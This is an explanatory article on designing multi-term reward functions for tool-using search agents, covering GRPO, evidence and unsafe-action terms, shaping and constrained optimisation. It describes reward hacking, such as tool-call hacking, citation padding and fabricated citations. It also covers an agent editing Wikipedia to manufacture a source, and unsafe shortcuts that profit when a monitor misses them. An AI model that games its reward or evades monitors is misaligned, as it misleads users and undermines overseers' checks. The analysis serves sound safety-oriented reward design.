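# Multi-term reward functions for grounded agents: rewarding evidence use and penalising unsupported claims and unsafe actions

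## How a reward with several terms trains a grounded agent

A grounded agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a web browser, and is meant to base its claims on what those tools return. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An agent can earn it by searching and reading, but also by guessing correctly, and even while citing a page it never opened. Designers therefore also reward evidence use and well-formed tool calls, and penalise claims that the retrieved material does not support and operations that nobody authorised. Each separately computed score is a reward term, and its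 weight is the number the designer multiplies it by before adding the terms together.

### One question, from search to answer

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open language models to query a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and printed several of the models' runs. In one run, the model had to name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The correct answer is McComb, Mississippi.

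The agent first reasons that it has to identify the singer, then writes a search query between two markers. When the markers appear, the surrounding program stops the model, runs the search and pastes the top three passages into the text, and the model continues writing. The first query, about the perfume, returned a passage naming Britney Spears. The second, about her birthplace, returned McComb. The agent then ran an unnecessary third search, on McComb itself, and answered. A rollout is the complete record of such an attempt, with every reasoning step, tool call and tool response, and the final answer. It ends when the agent answers or uses up its budget of actions, which Jin and colleagues set at four. For comparison, they trained a model by reinforcement learning without a search engine. That model named Beyoncé as the singer and answered Houston.

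Jin and colleagues gave each rollout one point if its final answer exactly matched the reference string and zero otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer or end state. A process reward depends on the steps the agent takes along the way, and could, for example, have penalised that third search.

### From scores to updates

A score by itself does not tell the training algorithm whether to encourage a rollout. Half a point may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, handles this by running the same task several times and comparing the rollouts with each other. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

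A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage sets the direction and size of the update: a positive value makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote in that rollout more probable, a negative value makes them less probable. GRPO also clips the gain from moving any token's probability far in one update, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

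Suppose an agent produces four rollouts for the perfume question. In the first, it searches twice and answers McComb, Mississippi. In the second, it answers Houston from memory. In the third, it reads that the perfume contains Louisiana magnolia and answers Louisiana. In the fourth, it uses all four of its actions without reaching an answer. Exact match scores the rollouts 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

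Had two of the four been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A lone success thus gets a stronger push than a common one, and by symmetry a lone failure gets a stronger push down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among the method's biases: dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. The standard deviation is then zero as well, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. The convention for the standard deviation matters a little too. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would turn 1.73 and −0.58 into 1.5 and −0.5. (The figures here divide by G.)

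GRPO's advantages depend on the relative spacing of the rewards within a group of rollouts. Adding the same constant to every rollout's reward changes no advantage, because the formula subtracts the group mean. A designer can therefore write a term as a bonus for doing something or as an equal penalty for failing to do it, with the same effect. Multiplying the total reward by a positive constant also has almost no effect, because the standard deviation in the formula scales by the same factor.

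In the outcome version of GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the superfluous third search about McComb would be reinforced as strongly as the two that found the answer. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a step-level version, in which a scorer rates each reasoning step and the algorithm normalises those ratings across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings from its own step onwards, so a low rating for a bad citation in step three reduces the advantage of tokens in steps one to three but not in step four.

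Tool use complicates training because much of the text in a rollout comes from the search engine rather than the agent. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved passages so that updates are computed only on text the model wrote. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 0.343 without it.

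GRPO is a common choice for search agents. *ReSearch* (2025) uses it to teach reasoning with search without labelled reasoning steps, and *DeepDiver* (2025) uses it on the open web. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative, trains a second model to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction where GRPO uses the group mean. In the Search-R1 experiments, GRPO learned faster but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Neither method scored consistently higher on the final tests. For GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* drew groups of 64 outputs per question, while Jin and colleagues drew groups of five.

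### What a reward for correctness alone leaves out

The Search-R1 results are a reason to take the simple reward seriously. It has no term for searching, but the agent searched more as training went on because searching led to right answers. The same 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 when trained this way, compared with 0.304 with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (one round of search, then an answer) and 0.276 when trained without search. On questions whose answers the model doesn't know, rewarding correctness already indirectly rewards the use of evidence.

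The exact-match reward fails where the agent can be right without evidence, and it doesn't distinguish between ways of being wrong. In another published run, the agent had to name the award for which a book that grew out of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" had been a finalist. Three searches returned descriptions of the article but no award. The agent answered National Magazine Award, but the reference answer was the Pulitzer Prize. This invented answer received zero, and the agent would also have received zero for abstaining, which means saying that the question cannot be answered from what is known or found. An agent that guesses correctly with probability p receives an average reward of p for guessing and zero for abstaining, so under this reward it should always guess.

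*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called tool-call hacking. It is a kind of reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. According to the paper, research agents usually train on a weighted average of an answer score and a format score, which checks whether the rollout follows the required layout. Under such a reward, it reports agents that rely on one tool whatever the question, and agents whose reasoning does not depend on what the tools return, so that changing the content of the passages has no effect on what follows. The paper attributes these failures to signals that reward calling tools rather than using their results. That explanation fits rewards with a format term better than it fits Search-R1, which has none. But a model trained on correctness alone can also learn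 to ignore the passages when it can answer from memory.

### The general form, and how to measure each term

A short post on a personal blog, *Reward Design for Grounded AI Agents*, gives the multi-term reward in a convenient general form:

R = R_answer + α R_evidence + β R_tool − γ R_unsupported − η R_unsafe

The Greek letters are the weights. The answer term has a weight of one, so each of the other weights sets how much its term counts relative to a correct answer. With α = 0.5, a full evidence score adds half as much reward as a correct answer. Someone must also decide how to compute each of the five terms, and most problems start with those decisions.

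R_answer is the easiest term to score. Exact match takes little computation but sometimes marks a correct answer wrong. Asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, the Search-R1 agent read a passage describing the record as self-titled, answered "Weezer" and scored zero, because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album". *Lucy* (Dao, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a small web-search agent, uses a substring match instead, which allows extra words. However, a substring test that only looks for the reference answer would also accept a list of five cities that includes the right one. A judge model, a language model that scores all or part of a rollout, can recognise that two differently worded answers agree, but it takes more computation and makes errors that the agent can learn to exploit. For Search-R1, Jin and colleagues decided against trained scorers,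 citing the extra computation and the sensitivity of language models to the particular form of the reward in large-scale training.

The evidence term, R_evidence, rewards the agent for using, or agreeing with, what the tools returned. One version that takes little compute is an identifier lookup. In the system of Ma and colleagues, every passage that a tool returns carries a unique identifier. From the second step on, the agent must open its reasoning by declaring whether the last tool response was helpful and, if so, which passages it is relying on. A parser gives the step +1 if three conditions hold: the tags are well formed, the declaration matches the citation (a "no" comes with no citation, a "yes" with at least one), and every cited identifier exists in the tool's list. Otherwise the step gets −1. The rollout's score is the average over these steps, or zero if the agent answered without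 using a tool. The lookup reliably catches fabricated citations, which refer to sources that do not exist or that the agent never retrieved. It does not check whether a real passage is relevant, so an agent that cited the passage about perfume ingredients as its source for Spears's birthplace would pass.

In a test of support, a human or a judge model reads a claim next to the passage meant to support it and decides whether the passage does support it. A claim that fails is unsupported, even if it happens to be true. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) told human raters to count an answer as supported only if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed any further information, the answer counted as unsupported. A model can learn to imitate these judgements, and theirs did so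 as part of its training.

R_unsupported normally comes from the same test as R_evidence with the sign reversed, so a designer can double-count without noticing. If R_evidence is the share of claims with support and R_unsupported is the share without it, then α R_evidence − γ R_unsupported equals (α + γ) R_evidence − γ. GRPO cancels the constant −γ, so the two terms act as one term with weight α + γ. They have separate effects only if they measure different things, for example if R_evidence measures valid identifiers and R_unsupported measures failed support tests.

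R_tool needs a parser and a counter. The parser checks that the call is well formed and that the tool ran it without an error, as the tool-execution reward in *Lucy* does. The counter compares the number of calls with a budget. Dao and colleagues also reward the ratio of pages opened to searches issued, reasoning that a good researcher reads more than it queries. This ratio doesn't measure whether the agent used the pages it opened. A budget can also be a constraint, meaning a limit kept separate from the reward that training maximises, like the four-action limit in Search-R1.

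R_unsafe counts unsafe operations, meaning tool calls that are harmful, destructive or outside what the agent was authorised to do. A designer can write rules, such as a list of permitted commands or a ban on writing outside one folder, or train a classifier to flag dangerous calls. Rules are predictable but miss whatever their author didn't think of. Classifiers can catch more kinds of unsafe call, but they also flag some safe calls and miss some dangerous ones. An unsafe action may well help a grounded agent answer the question. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an agent that could fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model happened to try it. To prevent this, they let their agent send search queries and follow existing links but not submit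 forms.

### Three rollouts scored by hand

Suppose the agent makes three more attempts at the perfume question. In rollout A it searches twice, cites the passage about Spears's birth and answers McComb, Mississippi. In rollout B it gives the same answer without searching. In rollout C it searches once, ignores the result, answers Houston and cites a biography under an identifier that no tool returned.

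R_evidence is 1 if the agent cites at least one passage and every cited identifier is real. R_tool is 1 if the agent makes at least one tool call and all its calls run within budget. R_unsupported adds 1 for an answer without support and another 1 for a fabricated citation. The weights, chosen only for illustration, are α = 0.5, β = 0.2, γ = 0.5 and η = 2.

| Rollout | R_answer | R_evidence | R_tool | R_unsupported | R_unsafe | Full sum | Advantage, correctness alone | Advantage, full sum |
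|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and grounded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | +0.71 | +1.21 |
| B: correct but guessed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.71 | +0.03 |
| C: wrong, invented source | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.41 | −1.24 |

Under correctness alone, A and B tie, and training encourages the lucky guess (B) exactly as much as the researched answer (A). Under the full sum, A leads clearly and B gets almost no push in either direction. B's advantage is near zero partly because of the other rollouts in its group. In a group with two rollouts like A, one B and one C, B's advantage drops to −0.27, whereas correctness alone would still give it +0.58. So as grounded rollouts become more common during training, the same weights start to discourage guessing.

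Rollout C gets 0.2 for a search it ignored, a small example of the loophole Ma and colleagues describe. Poorly chosen weights can create larger loopholes. If a fourth rollout cites the real passage about the perfume but answers Louisiana, its identifier and tool call are valid but its answer is wrong and unsupported. It scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, below the correct guess. With α raised to 1, it scores 0.7, above the correct guess, although its citation has no bearing on its answer. Unsafe actions can also be reinforced. If the agent in rollout A had edited a wiki page to produce the passage it cites, and the other checks were fooled, its total with α back at 0.5 would be 1.7 − 2 = −0.3. That is well below an honest guess but still above rollout C, so in a group with enough rollouts like C it would have a positive advantage and training would reinforce the edit. In a weighted sum, other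 terms can offset any penalty, including those for unsafe operations, which is the main argument for moving some of these operations out of the sum and into constraints. The table also normalises the total; normalising each term separately before adding would give different advantages from the same scores.

### A gate in place of a plain sum

One way to stop good behaviour from compensating for a wrong answer is a gate, a rule that pays one reward term only if another condition, usually a correct answer, is met. *Lucy* has a fully specified example. Dao and colleagues first add up a behaviour score b from five terms: successful tool execution (weight 0.2), adherence to the response format (0.2), length of reasoning (0.1), valid tags (0.1) and the ratio of page visits to searches (3.0). The reward in the first stage of training is then

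R = r_correct × log(1.001 + r_correct × b)

where r_correct is 1 or 0. A wrong answer earns zero however tidy the rollout was, and for a right answer the logarithm makes each further improvement in b worth less than the one before.

A term's weight in the formula can be a poor guide to its actual influence. An agent that opens two pages per search earns 0.71 on the ratio term, which adds 2.1 to b, about ten times what a successful tool call adds. The reasoning-length term is a probability density spread over hundreds of tokens, and as printed it never rises above 0.005, so with a weight of 0.1 it has practically no effect. The penalty for broken tags fixes b at −0.5, which makes the reward for a correct answer log(0.501), or about −0.69, while a wrong answer earns zero. Read literally, the formula therefore ranks a right answer with an unclosed tag below any wrong answer. The second stage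 of training drops the logarithm and multiplies three yes-or-no conditions (correct answer, perfect format, valid tags), which removes this anomaly but also removes every reward for search behaviour. The finished agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 78.3% on the factual benchmark SimpleQA when connected to web search, but we can't tell from this score how much any one term contributed.

### A short history up to 2023

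Rewarding a language model for using evidence predates GRPO, and at first relied on human judgement rather than parsers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search, click, scroll and quote in a text-only browser. Each quotation became a reference for the final answer. The model learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, under instructions to look for relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Nakano and colleagues also collected more detailed annotations but trained only on the overall preference, so a single score covered both sourcing and writing quality. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That model generated 64 answers and kept the one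 the reward model ranked highest, without any reinforcement learning. This worked better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues also warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represented the evidence.

GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, attached a verbatim quotation to each answer. Constrained generation guaranteed that the quotation occurred in the source, so the system could not invent one. Raters judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The reward model learned from about 33,000 rated pairs to predict the preferred answer and, as a side task, whether a response was both plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning still maximised a single score. The system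 also used this score to decide when to abstain, replying "I don't know" if it fell below a chosen threshold. On a filtered set of factual questions, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported, and over 90% when it attempted only the 70% of questions where its score was highest. Truthfulness did not improve on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because a quotation can support a false claim.

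DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow followed later in 2022. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used fine-grained human feedback to replace the single score with separate rewards whose weights could be adjusted.

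## What theory says about adding rewards and penalties together

The weights in a summed reward set how much of one term offsets another. With η = 2, the penalty for one detected unsafe operation cancels the reward for two correct answers, and training pushes the agent towards accepting a penalty when doing so gains a larger reward.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose an agent can take an unsafe shortcut, such as opening a file it has no permission to read. The shortcut raises its chance of a correct answer by d. A monitor detects the shortcut with probability q, and each detection costs η. On average, the shortcut then changes the reward by

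d − qη

so it pays whenever d exceeds qη. If the shortcut adds 30 percentage points (d = 0.3) and the monitor catches one case in five (q = 0.2), η must exceed 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 to make it unprofitable. A designer who sets η = 1, thinking that an unsafe act should cancel out a correct answer, leaves the agent an average profit of 0.1 per shortcut.

The necessary penalty grows as the detection probability q falls. With q = 0.05 it is 6, and with q = 0 no penalty is large enough. Training can also lower q. If the monitor misses some versions of the shortcut more often than others, those versions earn more reward and the agent drifts towards them.

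Because monitors raise false alarms, a very large η can also deter useful actions. Suppose a harmless, useful tool call adds g = 0.1 to the chance of success, and the monitor wrongly flags it with probability f = 0.02. The agent makes the call only if g exceeds fη, so η must stay below 5. With q = 0.2, any penalty between 1.5 and 5 deters the shortcut without deterring the useful call. With q = 0.05, deterring the shortcut takes a penalty above 6, so no value does both, and the designer needs a better monitor.

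A large penalty also distorts the comparison within a GRPO group. For example, a group might contain two honest correct answers, one honest wrong answer, and one correct answer from a detected shortcut. With η = 6, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −5, and the advantages are 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 and −1.71. Training reinforces the honest wrong answer because its advantage is positive. Without the penalised rollout in the group, the wrong answer's advantage would have been −1.41.

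The same arithmetic applies to the other weights. A penalty for wrong answers, for instance, determines how confident an agent should be before it answers instead of abstaining.

### Policies that no weights select

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. For example, an agent might have three available policies, each scored from 0 to 1 on correctness and safety. A reckless policy scores (1, 0), a cautious one (0, 1) and a moderate one (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto optimal, meaning no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

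If correctness has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the reckless policy scores w, the cautious policy scores 1 − w, and the moderate policy scores 0.4 for any w. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the moderate policy never scores highest. On a graph of correctness against safety, it lies below the straight line between the other two policies, and *gTLO* (2022) explains that linear sums miss policies in this position.

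If the agent may randomise, it can follow the reckless policy half the time and the cautious policy the other half. It then averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the moderate policy on both objectives. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* for environments with finitely many states and actions. When policies may randomise, the achievable averages form a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape without dents), and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. This more favourable result is the relevant one for language models, because they sample their tokens and can settle on a whole strategy with the first few.

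But the weights give the designer little control. At w = 0.5, the reckless policy, the cautious policy and every mixture of the two score 0.5. At w = 0.51 the reckless policy scores highest, and at w = 0.49 the cautious one does. No weight makes the even mixture the only best policy. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with a pair of actions scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

Averages also hide what happens in individual rollouts. Under the even mixture, half the rollouts are completely unsafe. Suppose every rollout of the moderate policy scores 0.4 on both objectives, and the designer cares about the lower of the two scores. The lower of the mixture's two *averages* is 0.5, which looks better than 0.4, but the lower score in each rollout of the mixture is 0. With a linear sum, applying the formula to the average scores gives the same result as applying it to each rollout and then averaging.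 With other formulas, the two methods can rank policies in opposite orders. For operations that can do irreversible harm, the score of each rollout seems more relevant.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers sometimes add a bonus only as guidance, because correct answers are too rare early in training to learn from. Such a bonus should help the agent find the best policy without changing which policy is best.

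*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a bicycle example to show how an added reward can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Each step costs one point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns two points and a step back loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it goes back and forth, and it scores more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

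Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = δ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and δ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. (Most papers write it as γ, but γ is already a weight here.) On the bicycle track, with δ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward earns three extra points and a step back loses them. Going back and forth then loses two points a round, as it did before the designer added the extra points.

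With δ = 1, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel over a rollout, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the requirement that Φ be zero in every final state. The total bonus is then −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same for any choice of Φ, even a bad one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

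A flat bonus for searching is not potential-based. Suppose each search adds 0.2 to the reward. The corresponding potential Φ would be 0.2 times the number of searches so far, but Φ has to return to zero when the agent answers, so the final step would subtract the total bonus from all the searches. The flat bonus omits this subtraction, so the agent gains from an extra search whenever the search lowers its chance of success by less than 20 percentage points. A flat bonus for each citation rewards padding in the same way.

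Giving the bonus only once per rollout removes the incentive to repeat the action, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which rollouts rank higher. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and an agent is right 80% of the time from memory but 60% of the time after a search that turns up confusing passages. A one-time search bonus of 0.3 then gives searching the higher expected reward, 0.9 against 0.8.

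The designer may want that change. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies under the original reward, so if that reward is correctness alone, a researched answer and a lucky guess remain tied. A designer who values evidence for its own sake has to break the tie, which potential-based shaping cannot do. The theorem is therefore a test for bonuses meant as guidance. A bonus for something the designer values in itself needs a weight, and choosing that weight brings back the exchange-rate problem.

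Potential-based shaping has no effect in the outcome version of GRPO. Every rollout of a question starts from the same state and so receives the same total bonus, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Shaping can only help where the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. *TACO* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for tool use. It tests whether the model would answer correctly before and after a tool call, and the reward is the difference between the two scores. If each test is scored 0 or 1, a call receives 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0 for changing nothing, and −1 for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Calling a tool brings no reward by itself, which removes the loophole in the flat bonus. The paper uses the 1999 theorem to motivate the form of the reward, not as a guarantee, because the method applies the difference to whole rollouts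 under GRPO's normalisation and the probe only approximates a state's value.

Shrinking a bonus to zero during training also keeps it from distorting the result. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues proposed this in 2022 after showing that an earlier method for converting any bonus into a potential could still change the best policy. Another option is to leave bonuses out. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the program around a language model, proves the shaping theorem for rollouts of limited length but sets every potential to zero in its experiments, so the reward depends only on the quality of the finished task.

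### Why a proxy is almost always hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward in place of the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. They call the two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and switching policies within the set to raise the proxy never lowers the true reward.

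Counting citations gives a simple example. The true values below are invented, on the assumption that irrelevant citations waste the reader's time:

| Policy | True value | Number of citations | Bonus for at least one citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites one relevant passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites one relevant and two irrelevant passages | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The padded answer scores higher than the answer with a single relevant citation on citation count but lower on true value, so the count is hackable. The capped bonus in the last column appears to fix this. It gives both answers the same score, but it doesn't reverse the true ranking of any pair among these three policies, so it is unhackable over this set.

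The repaired reward is still hackable if the agent can randomise. A policy that cites the relevant passage 75% of the time and cites nothing otherwise has a true value of 0.75 and an average bonus of 0.75. Constant padding has a true value of only 0.5 but a bonus of 1, so the bonus and the true value rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens. Over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The example shows the idea behind their simpler proof, which is for agents that can mix whole policies. Padding has the same true value as a mixture with 50% relevant citations, but it earns the same bonus as one with 100%. Any mixture between those two shares therefore has a higher true value than padding but a lower bonus. Such a gap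 exists for some policy unless the two rewards agree everywhere. The result still holds when considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

For a grounded agent, adding a reward term can remove one known reversal, as a test of citation relevance would here, but no set of terms removes all of them unless it reproduces the designer's own ranking of every policy. Skalse and colleagues stress, however, that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a reversal however small it is, and even if training would never reach the policies involved. They advise restricting the policies available to the agent or limiting how hard training optimises the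 proxy, and validating the result before deployment.

### Replacing the weights with something else

Other ways of combining objectives require a different kind of decision from the designer. The table applies five of them to the reckless, cautious and moderate policies, again assuming that every rollout of the moderate policy scores 0.4 on both objectives.

| Method | What the designer sets | Choice among the three policies | Choice if the agent may randomise |
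|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each objective (here equal) | Reckless or cautious, tied | Any mixture of reckless and cautious, all tied |
| Constraint | A limit (here average safety of at least 0.4) | Moderate | Reckless 60% of the time, cautious 40% |
| Strict priority | An order (here safety first) | Cautious | Cautious |
| Gate | A condition for payment (here each rollout earns its correctness multiplied by its safety) | Moderate | Moderate |
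| Tchebycheff | A target for each objective (here 1) and a weight on each shortfall (here equal) | Moderate | Half reckless, half cautious |

**Constraints.** A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the agent maximises its average reward while keeping an average cost below a limit L. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, a conceptual paper about behavioural health, give the basic update:

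λ ← λ + step size × (measured cost − L)

The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the agent is inside it.

Suppose the limit allows detected unsafe operations in 2% of rollouts, and the agent takes the shortcut from the first example every time. The monitor then detects it in 20% of rollouts, and with a step size of 1 the multiplier λ rises by 0.18 per update. After nine updates λ passes 1.5, and the shortcut no longer increases the agent's expected reward. The designer doesn't need to know d or q. But the limit covers only what the monitor detects, and with q = 0.2 a detected rate of 2% means the agent takes the shortcut in 10% of rollouts. As with weights, the agent's behaviour can also switch abruptly. An agent that responded immediately would drop the shortcut, then return to it once λ had slowly fallen back to 1.5.

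*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learned to predict helpfulness, which became the reward, and another learned to predict harmfulness, which became the cost. Dai and colleagues first constrained the cost of every response, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They argued that a fixed ratio between the two objectives risks over-emphasising one, whereas a multiplier adjusts as the model's behaviour changes.

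Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a moving multiplier guarantees the limit only on average across training iterations and makes training unstable. They propose a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, with no penalty below it. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a penalty weight of at least R_max / ε keeps the excess within ε, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. This is the exchange-rate argument applied to the worst case. For a maximum reward of 1 and an excess of at most 0.01, the weight must be at least 100. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight, which gives up that bound. Their limit also applies to the average cost, not to each response. Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Reinforcement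 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), a successor to Safe RLHF, adds a probabilistic one.

Under **strict priority**, the designer ranks the objectives, and a lower one matters only when policies tie on the higher ones. If safety ranks above correctness, no gain in correctness can make up for a loss of safety. But exact ties are rare when a classifier supplies the safety score. A rollout rated 0.031 for danger would lose to one rated 0.030 however much better its answer was, so designers usually need a threshold below which differences don't count.

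Large enough weights can reproduce a priority ordering. With the illustrative weights used earlier (α = 0.5, β = 0.2, γ = 0.5), the terms other than safety add up to between −1 and 1.7, so any η above 2.7 ranks every rollout with a detected unsafe operation below every rollout without one. This ordering does not account for undetected operations. If the monitor detects only one in five unsafe operations, η would need to exceed 13.5 for the average penalty to outweigh the largest possible gain.

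Thresholds can also lead to a poor policy when outcomes are partly random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example in which the agent discards every action whose expected value on the first objective falls below a threshold, then takes the fastest of the rest. Although each choice follows this rule, the resulting policy is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available policy does at least as well on every objective and better on one.

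The designer of a gate must choose the condition for a reward and the score for a rollout that doesn't meet it. *RetroAgent* (2026), about an agent that plans the synthesis of molecules, gives a positive reward only for a complete route to available ingredients. A rollout that never produces a well-formed tool call gets −1.5, a lower score than a genuine but unsuccessful search gets. Each turn with a tool error or no valid call subtracts another 0.05.

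A gate on correctness also removes information, because the agent learns nothing about evidence use from a GRPO group in which every rollout is wrong. If the gate also applies to the penalty for unsafe operations, an unsafe act that leads to a wrong answer goes unpenalised.

Safety can be the gate instead, so that a rollout with a detected unsafe operation earns zero. This may deter little, because the agent can lose no more than the reward it would have earned. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time without an unsafe shortcut and 70% of the time with it, and detection doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the monitor catches 20% of cases (q = 0.2), the shortcut earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 on average, compared with 0.40 for working without it. The gate deters the shortcut only if the monitor catches more than 43% of cases. A safety gate therefore still needs a penalty that takes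 the reward below zero, unless detection is good.

**Tchebycheff scalarisation.** Scalarisation turns several objectives into one number. In the Tchebycheff version, the designer sets a target for each objective, normally the best value any policy can reach, and the agent minimises its largest weighted shortfall. With targets of 1 and weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both the reckless and cautious policies, 0.3 for the moderate policy, and 0.25 for an even mixture of reckless and cautious.

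Unlike the weights of a sum, these weights can select any point along the line. Weights of 0.25 on correctness and 0.75 on safety produce a mixture that is reckless 25% of the time, and a small change in the weights moves the mixture slightly. Qiu and colleagues favour the method for this reason. However, a designer must estimate the best attainable value of each objective, and the maximum makes the formula hard to optimise directly. Qiu and colleagues rewrite it so that a second set of weights shifts during training towards the objectives with the largest shortfalls. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of the formula works better than a weighted sum when the achievable outcomes have dents, but still struggles when they also have gaps.

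### The case for the simple sum

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear sums as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in such problems. One good reason to use them is that the dent that hides the moderate policy disappears when agents may randomise. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) chooses a linear sum for this reason, and because many reinforcement-learning methods assume that the values of successive steps add up, which they don't after a non-linear transformation. The second reason matters less for GRPO with one reward per rollout, since the designer can put any formula into that reward, including a gate. It still matters for constraints and Tchebycheff scalarisation, which depend on averages over many rollouts and need estimates that change during training.

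A constraint still implies an exchange rate between reward and penalty. When policies may randomise, the best policy within a limit also maximises a weighted sum whose weight is the final value of the multiplier λ. Adjusting λ is therefore a way to search for a weight, and someone who already knows a suitable value can fix it and avoid the oscillation. A fixed weighted sum is also easier to inspect, because anyone can recompute a rollout's score from its terms and see which trade-offs the sum rewards.

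A constraint requires the designer to set a limit on how often something like an unauthorised deletion can happen, which an organisation may be able to state. Setting a penalty weight means deciding how many correct answers one such deletion is worth, and that question has no obvious answer. Keerthana and Gupta count the explicit limit among the main reasons to prefer a constraint. Both methods depend on the same monitor. If an operation should never happen, the designer can remove it from the agent's tools, as Nakano and colleagues did with web forms, and then needs neither a weight nor a limit for it.

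## Training experiments that reward evidence use and price tool calls

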